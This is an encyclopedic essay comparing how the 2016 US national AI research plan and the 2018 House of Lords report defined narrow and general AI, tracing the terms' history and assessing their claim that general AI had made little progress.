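# Narrow and General Artificial Intelligence: The Distinction in National Strategies and the Dispute over Progress

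## The two reports and the terms they inherited

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do. Writers commonly divide these machines into narrow and general ones. A narrow AI system performs one or a few specified tasks, such as playing chess or recognising handwriting, and cannot do others until engineers rebuild or retrain it. General AI would have broad, human-like cognitive abilities. In 2016 and 2018 two official bodies, one American and one British, used this distinction to describe the state of the field, and both concluded that nearly all progress had been in narrow AI. How well that judgement has held up depends a good deal on what the two terms mean, and they had several meanings before either body used them.

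### Who wrote the reports, and why

The American document is the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), hereafter the 2016 plan. The council coordinates science policy across the US federal government. In June 2016 its new subcommittee for monitoring machine learning and AI told the subcommittee that coordinates federal computing research to draw up a plan. The work went to a task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, then director of the agency that funds advanced research for the US intelligence services. The task force's other members came from a range of agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the National Security Agency.

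The task force had to decide where federal research money would do the most good, especially in areas that companies were unlikely to fund. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The task force named seven priorities, and general AI appears under the first, long-term research. The task force set no policy on how anyone should use AI, and it left the effects on jobs to economists elsewhere in government. Because its report was meant to guide funding, any lack of progress it described was also a reason to fund research.

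The British document is *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Lords report). The upper house of Parliament set up the committee in June 2017 to examine what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. Its thirteen members, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, were legislators rather than specialists. They collected 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses, visited the London AI company DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network. Their recommendations covered data, schools, the health service and legal liability, among other subjects, and they advised against AI-specific regulation for the time being. Because they wanted to know how AI was affecting people's lives, they considered general AI mostly a distraction, set it aside early and used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless they stated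 otherwise.

### The vocabulary of machine learning

Both groups described a field that had moved from hand-written rules to machine learning. In the 1980s its best-known products were expert systems. To build one, engineers questioned a specialist and wrote the answers down as "if this, then that" rules, which a computer then applied, for instance to work out a dose of antibiotics. These programs could not learn, whereas a machine learning system uses examples to learn how to get from inputs to outputs.

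This process produces an AI model, a program that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "turtle". Most models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a signal on. The Lords committee used the turtle to explain a network with many layers, in which early layers respond to the brightness of single pixels, later ones to edges and then to combinations of edges, and the last one outputs the animal's name. The network's adjustable numbers, chiefly the weights, are called its parameters.

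Training sets a network's parameters, which at first give useless answers. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. When a person attaches the right answer to a picture, the picture becomes a labelled example. The 2016 task force observed that image recognition relied on people labelling thousands of pictures, whereas a person can often learn a new category from a few.

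A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with an agreed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems with one another or with people. The task force cited a 2016 competition to detect spreading breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. The best AI entry had an error rate of 7.5 percent, and a pathologist who reviewed the same images had an error rate of 3.5 percent. Combining the two reduced the error rate to 0.5 percent. These results are impressive, but they cover one question about one type of image, and a benchmark of this kind does not measure what else the system can do.

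The Lords committee's box of common terms omits two that now appear in almost every discussion of AI. One is "language model", a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. No one has to label the text, because the word that comes next serves as the correct answer. The continuation of a text may be a translation, a legal summary or computer code, so a single language model can attempt many kinds of task. The other term is "agent", a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. It might run some code, then choose its next step based on the result. Most agents today combine a language model with a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

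The harness, the software around a model, complicates any claim that the model is narrow or general. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate its parts and because people do not use the bare model. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model can then be judged more or less intelligent depending on its harness.

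### Dartmouth and the General Problem Solver

The founders of the field had no separate word for general AI. In August 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that ten men spend two months studying the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four signatories, from Dartmouth College, Harvard, IBM and Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Both the task force and the Lords committee quoted the proposal when explaining what AI was. The proposal's aim was plainly general, but it promised only a significant advance on "one or more of these problems" over a summer. The gap between the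 field's general aim and the parts of it that researchers can work on has existed ever since.

In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created an early program with "general" in its name, the General Problem Solver, which they intended as a universal problem-solving machine. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the program. It compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for a move that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that move, the program made removing the obstacle a new, smaller goal and repeated the process.

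The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the method. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk has to reach the target peg, but the others sit on top of it, so the first subgoal is to move them off. Moving the second-largest disk requires another subgoal.

The program was general because its strategy was separate from its knowledge of any particular problem. In principle, the same strategy could be applied to a puzzle or a geometry proof, provided that someone supplied the rules of the new subject as data. But a person first had to put each problem into exact symbols, with a measurable distance between start and goal, and most problems outside puzzles and formal logic do not come in that form. A system can therefore be general in its method and still be useful for only a small share of tasks.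 For Newell, the program was part of a larger project. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes a whole career spent on the nature of the human mind.

Confidence in the larger aim then fell. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. According to the Lords committee's summary, he doubted that general AI could be achieved within the century, if at all. Expert systems, which each covered a single subject, were the commercial success of the 1980s. The committee cites an estimate that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies were developing or maintaining them by the end of that decade.

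### Strong and weak AI

"Strong AI" is often used as another name for general AI, but the philosopher John Searle (1980) introduced the phrase in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for a thesis about minds. The thesis was that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains how people do the same. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which he did not dispute.

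Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could infer that he had not eaten it, even though that detail was not in the story. Some admirers held that the program understood the story. Searle replied by imagining himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands symbols back. The people outside regard the batches as a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns as answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running a program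 cannot be enough for understanding.

One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. A defender can still insist that a second system, separate from the man's English-speaking self, understands it. Searle objects that the only reason to believe this is the quality of the answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers prove understanding.

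None of this depends on how many things a machine can do. Schank's program had a single skill, and people already claimed it had a mind. If Searle is right, extending its rules to every subject a person can discuss would make it general, but it would still understand nothing. Now suppose engineers limited the program to restaurant stories but built it out of something with the same causal powers as brain tissue, which Searle accepts would be enough for thought. That machine might consciously follow the stories and be incapable of anything else. Since both machines are conceivable, evidence that a system has a mind would not show that it is general, or vice versa.

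### The coining of "artificial general intelligence"

The phrase "artificial general intelligence", now usually AGI, appears in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations", such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, or planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be "conscious", which distinguishes his idea from Searle's. Burnell and colleagues quote the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it more abstract than Gubrud's test of whether a machine could replace people in an economy and an army.

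Few people noticed the paper, and the term came into use independently of it. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". He asked friends for something less provocative, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg is a co-author of the paper by Burnell and colleagues, which dates the proposal to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

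It is harder to establish who first used "narrow AI". Goertzel recalls that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI" at the time, and that he and Pennachin disliked the pairing. The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed a poor description of a program like Deep Blue, a very strong chess player. Searle had also given "strong AI" a separate technical meaning. "General" avoided both problems and echoed psychology, where "general intelligence" is what IQ tests are supposed to measure.

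The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* differs from Gubrud's in ways people still disagree about. It requires a "reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. It makes no comparison with the human brain and sets no level of performance. By this standard, a system that learned many new things rather badly might qualify, while one that matched experts across the whole economy but could learn nothing new would fail. Gubrud's wording tends to favor the second system. Goertzel himself had doubts about the word "general", because he thought that no real intelligence is totally general and that systems differ in how general they are. If he is right, narrow and general are two ends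 of a scale, and there may be no sharp point at which a machine crosses from one to the other.

The term spread through meetings. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that many researchers had kept such ambitions private for fear of harming their reputations. He and Bruce Klein organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference began at the University of Memphis in 2008. In the interview, Goertzel uses "narrow AI" for the mainstream work he had turned away from as a student in the 1980s. He had dropped "Real AI" as a title partly because, he conceded, narrow AI is real AI too.

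By 2016 the contrast was common enough that a government task force used it with little explanation. The 2016 plan uses the term "general AI", which it distinguishes by the range of cognitive domains in which a system functions well, though it also speculates that future systems might acquire "understanding" (in quotation marks in the original). The Lords committee preferred the longer term, and described a machine able to "think, or at least simulate convincingly" the intellectual capacities of a human being. That wording allows for both thinking and simulated thinking, which Searle had tried to separate, and does not choose between them.

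## How the 2016 and 2018 reports define narrow and general AI

The American task force and the British Lords committee defined narrow AI in nearly the same way. The committee defined general AI much more strictly, so a machine could meet the American definition without meeting the British one.

### The task force's definition

The main definition in the 2016 plan is a single paragraph under the heading "Pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence". A narrow system performs an individual task in a specialised, well-defined domain, such as speech recognition or translation. It works only on the tasks its designers built it for and needs substantial re-engineering to handle a wider range of problems. A system can be narrow however well it performs. The task force's two examples, which people were already calling "superhuman", were IBM's Watson, which had beaten two of the best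 players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Se-dol.

The same paragraph presents general AI as a long-term research goal. Researchers want systems with "the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence" in a broad range of cognitive domains, and the task force named learning, language, perception, reasoning, creativity and planning. It expected broad learning abilities to let such systems transfer knowledge between domains and learn interactively from experience and from people. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, from a Stanford expert panel in 2021, describes the goal in almost the same way, as a system with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence.

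The phrase about human intelligence could mean that the machine has to resemble a person, or only that it has to be as adaptable as one. The second reading fits the plan better, because the task force listed "human-like AI" on the next page as a separate research goal, concerned with how systems learn and whether they can explain themselves in ways people understand. Medical students can learn a procedure by watching a doctor perform it, and a master Go player has played only a few thousand games, whereas a person would need hundreds of years to play as many games as AlphaGo needed for its training. A machine that became as versatile as a person by entirely different means would still meet the task force's definition of general AI.

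The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a companion report for policymakers dated one day earlier, has a stricter definition. It defines general AI as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across "the full range of cognitive tasks", while the plan requires only a broad range. A machine with one large gap in its abilities might therefore meet the plan's definition but could not meet the companion report's. The word "apparently" makes behaviour the test, whether or not the machine has a mind.

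The companion report also explains why narrow systems need so much re-engineering. It describes narrow AI as a collection of separate problems, which engineers solve with a shared toolkit of methods plus some algorithms written for each problem. AlphaGo, for example, combined deep learning with Monte Carlo search, which explores possible continuations of a game by sampling them. Both methods have many other uses, but the finished program played only Go. Engineers who wanted to use it for translation could have kept some of the toolkit but would have had to replace most of the rest.

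### The Lords committee's definition

The Lords committee first defined AI as a whole. It had received dozens of definitions from witnesses and adopted one from a government white paper, which defines AI as technologies that perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. The committee added that AI systems at the time could usually learn or adapt. In a footnote, it called the lack of an agreed definition unsurprising because natural intelligence has no widely accepted definition either.

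The committee defined narrow AI as systems that perform specific tasks that would require intelligence in a human being. These systems may outperform people at those tasks, but they can perform only a limited range. The committee did not mention re-engineering. It defined general AI as a machine with broad cognitive abilities that has, or convincingly simulates, all of a person's intellectual capacities, and perhaps surpasses them. Such a machine would essentially be intellectually indistinguishable from a human being.

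This comes close to the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and has to guess whether it is a person or a computer. When the Lords debated the report, Hanworth (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, observed that Turing's test had greatly influenced the popular idea of AI. The committee did not say how anyone would check its version of the test. Passing for human in one conversation is clearly not enough. The report opens with a story set in the near future in which "Sarah" at the bank helps a customer order a replacement card, and the customer realises only later that Sarah is software. Sarah is convincing but narrow, because the call exercises only a few human capacities. A fair test would have to cover all human capacities, and academics in Cambridge had told visiting committee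 members that there were no good ways of measuring intelligence in its various forms.

There is also some tension in the definition, because a machine that surpassed people would be easy to tell from a person. It could, for example, multiply two twenty-digit numbers instantly. The committee presumably meant that the machine would have everything a human mind has, and might have more. The separate conditions in the two reports are listed below.

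| Condition | 2016 plan | Lords report |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow AI** | | |
| Range of tasks | Individual tasks in specialised, well-defined domains | Specific tasks, limited in range |
| Kind of task | No condition | Would require intelligence in a person |
| Use on other tasks | Only after significant re-engineering | No condition |
| Skill | May be superhuman | May surpass people |
| **General AI** | | |
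| Range of abilities | A broad range of cognitive domains, with six named | All human intellectual capacities |
| Comparison with people | As flexible and versatile | Essentially indistinguishable intellectually, or better |
| Transfer of knowledge | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Learning from experience and from people | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Real thought | Not mentioned | Either thought or a convincing simulation |

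The committee had little need to mention transfer or learning, because people do both and a machine with every human intellectual capacity would too. Any machine that meets the Lords definition should therefore meet the American one, but the reverse does not hold.

The Lords definition is also all or nothing, so it is hard to use to describe partial progress. By January 2026 at least one peer preferred a graded scheme. In *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Tarassenko (2026) used five levels of AI from a Google DeepMind paper.

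### Garris's six contrasts

A single slide in Michael Garris's *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) contrasts narrow and general AI in six ways. Garris, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), co-chaired the subcommittee that commissioned the plan and had served on the task force, so the slide is good evidence of how someone close to the plan understood the two terms.

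| Narrow | General |
|---|---|
| Tied to one application or a limited task | Performs general, human-like intelligent action |
| Relies on fixed models of its domain, which programmers supply | Teaches itself and reasons with its surroundings |
| Learns from thousands of labelled examples | Learns from a few examples, from unstructured data, or from both |
| Performs reflexive tasks without understanding | Has the full range of human cognitive abilities |
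| Cannot transfer knowledge to other domains or tasks | Transfers knowledge to new domains and tasks |
| Today's AI | "Future AI?" |

The contrast based on transfer matches the plan most closely. The others add conditions that appear elsewhere in the plan or are absent from it. The contrast in the number of examples comes from the task force's remarks on image recognition, but the task force's definition of general AI doesn't specify a number. Garris's "full range" of human abilities is the standard used in the companion report. He also added understanding, which John Searle had argued was separate from what a machine can do.

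The slide describes a typical system of 2017 well, but it is less useful as a set of tests because real systems can have features from both columns. An expert system follows fixed rules and learns from no examples, yet everyone would call it narrow. Language models learn from unlabelled text, which puts them in the right-hand column for data regardless of their other abilities. The last row also makes the date part of the definition, so under a strict reading no existing system could be general.

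### Five systems tested against the definitions

Watson performed one task, producing short answers to *Jeopardy!* clues. The task force counted tasks rather than subjects, so Watson was narrow by its count. It was also narrow by the Lords definition, since answering quiz questions is a specific task that takes intelligence in a person. Someone who counted subjects instead might have called Watson fairly general, because the clues can be about almost anything. Neither report has a rule for deciding what counts as one task.

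AlphaGo is a simpler case because it played a single game. It learned from experience, which is one of the abilities the task force expected of general AI, but everything it learned was about Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, is harder to classify because it also learned chess. UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn’t turn on us?* (2018), published two days after the Lords report, presents this as a hint of where AI was heading. DeepMind used the same learning method for both games, but it supplied the rules and trained separate parameters for each. That is far less work than writing a chess program by hand, but the task force gave no measure of "significant" re-engineering, so whether it qualifies depends on the reader.

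A speech recogniser turns sound into text. It can transcribe a lecture on contract law and then a recipe for soup without being rebuilt, but the task is the same. It can write down a speaker's question but cannot answer it, so engineers who want a voice assistant have to connect it to other programs. The recogniser is narrow by both definitions, and it fits Garris's left-hand column well, since developers at the time trained such systems on large numbers of transcribed recordings.

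A pocket calculator is harder to classify. It performs a few tasks in a well-defined domain, far outperforms people at them and cannot do anything else. Long division also takes some intelligence when a person does it, so the calculator seems to meet the Lords committee's conditions for narrow AI as well. The committee wrote only that AI systems *usually* learn, so a calculator's inability to learn does not exclude it. Hardly anyone calls a calculator AI, but this is mostly habit. The National Science and Technology Council noted in its companion report that people may think a problem requires AI until someone solves it, and then regard the solution as routine data processing. The Lords committee used an older version of this point as an epigraph: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The two definitions of narrow AI can be used to sort systems that people already accept as AI,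 but not to decide whether a system is AI in the first place.

The last case is an imaginary machine that learns from manuals, human tutors and its own trials. It writes clear technical prose, interprets sonar and X-ray images, plans supply routes and invents new kinds of bridge. It uses its knowledge of water flow to model traffic. But it has no grasp of humour or embarrassment and could not explain why a widow might keep her husband's old coat, so anyone who talked to it for five minutes would know it was a machine.

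This machine meets the American conditions. It works in all six named domains, transfers knowledge between subjects, and learns from both experience and people. The task force asked for a broad range of domains, not every one, so the machine qualifies despite the fair objection that human versatility includes understanding other people and that the list of domains was not meant to be complete. The machine fails the Lords definition on two counts, because it lacks some human intellectual capacities and because nobody would mistake its mind for a person's. It might even count as narrow under that definition, since its range of abilities is, strictly speaking, limited. It would also fail the companion report's test, so the disagreement is not simply between the United States and Britain.

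The two American definitions also leave some possible systems unclassified, although the task force wrote that AI approaches can be divided into narrow and general, which suggests that every system must be one or the other. For example, a program that could handle fifty different kinds of task without re-engineering would not be narrow. It would not be general either if it carried nothing over from one kind of task to another and learned nothing after its training.

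### The third wave and the case for public money

The task force used the distinction to show where research should go next, in a short history of AI in three waves. The history came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. John Launchbury, who worked at DARPA and was a member of the task force, began presenting it in 2015, according to *John Launchbury*, a page from Galois, the company he founded. A blog post, *three waves of ai* (2016), describes a talk in which he presented it, a month before the plan appeared.

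The first wave consisted of rule-based programs such as expert systems, which handled uncertainty badly. The second was machine learning. Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, illustrated the change with a race for driverless vehicles over 140 miles of dirt track. No vehicle finished in 2004. The vehicles followed their satellite waypoints very accurately but missed obstacles or detected ones that were not there. In 2005 five vehicles finished, and Prabhakar credited a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from incoming sensor data. She also placed AlphaGo, image recognition and Apple's assistant Siri in the second wave. In her view, such systems were good at classifying and predicting, but they had little ability to reason and could not take account of context.

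DARPA called the third wave "contextual adaptation". Its systems would build explanatory models of parts of the world, and would learn and reason as they encountered new situations. Gunning illustrated this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* with a picture of a cat. A second-wave system labels it a cat with a probability of 0.93. The system he wanted would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, so that a user could judge when to trust the system.

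The 2016 plan describes the third wave in almost the same words as Prabhakar's slides, but calls it a wave of "explanatory and general AI technologies". Her slides don't mention general AI, so the task force seems to have added it. It reasoned that a system with a model of why things happen could learn faster and apply past experience to new problems. This is plausible, since someone who understands why bridges stand up can design one for a river they have never seen, but it is still a conjecture, and the task force hedged it with "may" and "might". A system could also be explanatory without being general, or the reverse. Gunning's cat recogniser could explain its answers perfectly and still be unable to recognise a dog, and a machine could master many subjects without being able to explain any of its answers. DARPA was nevertheless working on several parts of what the task force called general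 AI. Gunning's list of remaining challenges includes learning from a single example, learning over a lifetime, learning from instruction, and common sense.

The case for public money rested on the timescale. Companies tend to do too little basic research because they bear the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to others. The task force pointed out that the foundations of the World Wide Web and of deep learning dated from the 1960s, and that both had needed more than thirty years of sustained research before they had transformative effects. It reported that most AI researchers thought general AI was still decades away, which would make it the sort of work that companies neglect. Public money for the third wave followed in September 2018, when DARPA (2018) announced a campaign worth more than $2 billion, over several years, for new and existing programmes. Its director, Steven Walker,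 wanted to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving".

This argument's weak point was its assumption about companies. DeepMind, which built one of the plan's two examples of narrow AI, belonged to Google and was openly pursuing general AI. When eight members of the Lords committee visited its offices in September 2017, they heard that one of its objectives was to develop the world's first general-purpose learning machine, which could adapt to any task.

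### Why the Lords set general AI aside

The Lords committee used the distinction to limit its inquiry to narrow systems, because these were the ones making progress and were likely to affect people's lives most. Its members had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane".

The story at the start of their report shows what they had in mind. Besides the call to Sarah, the main character's day involves an alarm app that tracks sleep, software that sorts email, a quick reading of a chest X-ray, and a bank's fraud detector. Together these systems cover much of ordinary life, but each is narrow. The fraud detector, for example, could not read the X-ray. The questions these systems raise, such as who is liable for a wrong diagnosis or who controls the data, do not depend on any machine being like a person.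 The US government's companion report similarly concluded that worries about superintelligent general AI should have little effect on current policy, because the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term ones.

This was a sensible way to limit an inquiry in 2018, and general AI was easy to set aside because its definition was so demanding. But the distinction left the committee without a good category for the machine DeepMind had described to its members. A system that could adapt to any task would not have to be indistinguishable from a person, so it could fall outside the definition of general AI, yet it would be odd to call it narrow.

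## The reports' claim that general AI had made little progress

In the 2016 plan, the National Science and Technology Council's task force wrote that "virtually all progress" had been in narrow AI and that "little progress has been made" in general AI. Eighteen months later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence went slightly further and reported "little to no progress". Each body stated its conclusion about general AI in a single sentence and did not argue it at length. They relied on different evidence.

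### What the American reports claimed

The task force's sentence follows a list of tasks at which machines had overtaken people: chess in 1997, trivia in 2011, Atari video games in 2013, image recognition and speech recognition in 2015, and Go in 2016. The task force thought that such milestones were coming faster. It gave a source for each milestone but none for its statement about general AI. Five pages later it added that existing systems were "still far from achieving" general AI. It also said, again without a source, that most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away, though it conceded that there was no general consensus.

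The National Science and Technology Council's companion report was more emphatic. It described a broad chasm between narrow and general AI, and said that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little headway over many decades. It also endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". Slator, a news site for the translation industry, quoted that line next to the council's praise for "remarkable progress" in narrow AI. Within a day of each other, one American document reported a consensus among industry experts and the other reported no general consensus among researchers. Both statements could be true, but they give different impressions of how settled the matter was.

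### Wooldridge's evidence to the Lords

The Lords committee's only cited source for its claim was written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, who had worked on AI for 25 years. At the first hearing, on 10 October 2017, Viscount Ridley summarised Wooldridge's evidence as a claim that there had "essentially been no progress in general AI" and asked him to explain it.

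In his answer, recorded in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, he described general AI as the dream of conscious machines that are aware of themselves and can hold a conversation like the one in the committee room. He believed that such machines were not in sight, though he did not think them impossible, and he allowed that researchers were getting better ideas about the brain. He said the real progress of the past decade had come in tasks such as recognising faces, where developers could collect a great many examples of the task done rightly and wrongly for a program to learn from. He described his claim as possibly provocative and something to discuss over a pint of beer.

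Lord Giddens then called the claim "rather central", and Wooldridge replied that "we need to be clear about what I meant by that". He kept to the same meaning afterwards in *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, where he wrote that recent advances had been confined to "very narrow domains" and that he saw no path from them to conscious machines.

The committee's report defines general AI differently, to include a machine that only simulates human intellectual capacities convincingly and need not be conscious. A lack of progress towards consciousness is poor evidence about progress towards such a simulation. Wooldridge's other point, that the successes were all in narrow tasks, does support what the committee wrote, but it was one expert's judgement, and he had offered the claim partly to start an argument. He also misjudged how close another technology was. At the same hearing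 he said of driverless cars that "the technology is solved", and thought it entirely plausible that they would be on British motorways within five years, but they were not.

Ridley had also objected that the new programs, unlike expert systems, could learn without an expert's knowledge, so "in that sense, they can learn anything". The committee never took up this objection. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, answered that people still had to program them to learn. She was right, but that doesn't refute Ridley's point. A program that has learned only to play Go is narrow, but its learning method might work on many other things.

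### From six milestones to a verdict

The reasoning behind both reports seems to have been roughly that general AI had not advanced because each of the famous successes was in a single task. On this view, doing one task well does not enable a machine to do others, and a collection of such machines is no more general than its members.

The successes were narrow, and some were narrower than the task force's list suggests. In the image recognition test, a system had to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, and it got five guesses. The human score came mostly from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who labelled 1,500 of the images and got about 5 percent wrong. The winning system of 2015 got about 3.6 percent wrong. The speech recogniser, from the Chinese company Baidu, beat human transcribers on most tests of clearly read English,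 but people did better with background noise or strong accents. The Atari program of 2013 outscored an expert player on three of seven games. The task force itself warned that most machine vision systems were easily confused by overlapping objects, which children can tell apart without trouble.

Having one skill also does not give a program others. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who gave evidence alongside Wooldridge, told the committee that people often see a robot perform one task and assume it can do whatever a person with that skill could do. Human abilities come together, so anyone who can play Go at a high level can also read a newspaper and find the way home. AlphaGo could do neither. If an engineer had installed all six record-holding programs on one computer, with a menu for choosing among them, the computer would have played chess and transcribed speech but been useless for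 a seventh task.

The problem is in the last step, because "progress" can mean either how close existing machines come to doing what a general AI would do, or whether researchers have found methods that will later help them build one. The computer with six programs would show little progress in the first sense, but judging the second requires examining how the programs work. The chess and trivia champions had very little in common. The four later systems, for Atari games, images, speech and Go, all used deep neural networks, which is a reason to suspect that a shared method was spreading from task to task.

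The task force's own plan included a good example in neural networks, which took decades to become useful. They could solve only very simple problems until hardware improved and researchers adapted the algorithms to it. An official who judged machine vision by its results in 1970 would have reported little progress. That would have been accurate about what machines could do, but part of the eventual solution already existed. The task force noted that lessons from narrow AI might help with general AI, but it did not consider whether part of the solution to general AI might likewise already exist in 2016.

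### Atari games, AlphaZero and the Transformer

The Atari work was the best evidence available to the task force that one method could handle a variety of tasks. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*. Their program received the screen's pixels, the score and the list of possible joystick moves. A neural network estimated how many points each move would eventually lead to. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random. It then used the result to adjust the network and improve its estimates. The researchers used the same network design and learning settings for boxing, pinball and driving games. On 29 of the 49 games the program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score, and on many it scored far higher than the tester.

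But the researchers trained a new network from scratch for every game, and what it learned did not carry over to other games. Although the design was fairly general, each trained network was therefore as narrow as a chess computer. Each one played for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human tester had about two hours of practice. The method also failed badly on some games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb ladders and fetch a key before scoring anything, the program scored zero because it almost never reached a reward from which it could learn.

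AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in December 2017, extended the pattern by using a single algorithm to learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It learned each game by playing against itself, without studying human games. Running on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook a leading chess program after about four hours of training and a leading shogi program in less than two. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the chess computer on the task force's list, had designed special chess chips and a scoring formula that took account of some 8,000 features of a position. They would have had to redo most of that work to make Deep Blue play shogi. AlphaZero's developers changed little between games beyond the rules and the way the program represented the board and moves.

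Adapting a program from one board game to another took far less re-engineering in 2017 than in 1997, so by the task force's own standard there had been progress, though only on a narrow kind of problem. Board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of them at almost no risk. Few problems outside games are like that, so in early 2018 someone could reasonably have doubted that much could be learned from AlphaZero about understanding a contract or comforting a child.

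The most important development of the period attracted much less public attention. *Attention Is All You Need*, published in June 2017 by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced a neural network design called the Transformer. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and had to carry information forward from beginning to end. A Transformer processes all the words together. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and combines information from them in proportion, so that in "the animal didn't cross the street because it was tired" it can connect "it" with "animal". It repeats this over several layers. Because the calculations for different words can run at the same time, the network trains much faster on modern chips.

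The researchers tested the Transformer mainly on translation, where it beat the best existing systems from English into German and into French. It also worked well, with little adjustment, at identifying the grammatical structure of English sentences, and they planned to try it on images, audio and video. In the same month an overlapping group of Google researchers, led by Łukasz Kaiser, described a single network trained on eight tasks at once, including translation, speech recognition, image recognition and writing captions for pictures. It did not match the best specialised systems, but training on all the tasks together improved its results on those with less data, sometimes even when the additional data came from a task that seemed unrelated.

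None of this was general AI. Kaiser's network could not have performed a ninth task without more training, and two language pairs and some grammar are a small part of what people do with language. Still, a single set of parameters handled sound, pictures and text, and researchers published this result ten months before the Lords report. The Transformer later became the basis of the large language models of the 2020s, but very few people could have foreseen that in 2017, and it would be unfair to blame a committee of legislators for missing it.

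### What researchers expected

The task force's statement that most researchers thought general AI was decades away is easier to check, because two groups surveyed researchers at around that time. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take part in a survey and received 170 replies. They invited participants in conferences on the theory of AI and on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that scientific work continued without serious disruption. The median respondent gave such a machine a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Among the most cited authors, 29 of whom replied, the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050.

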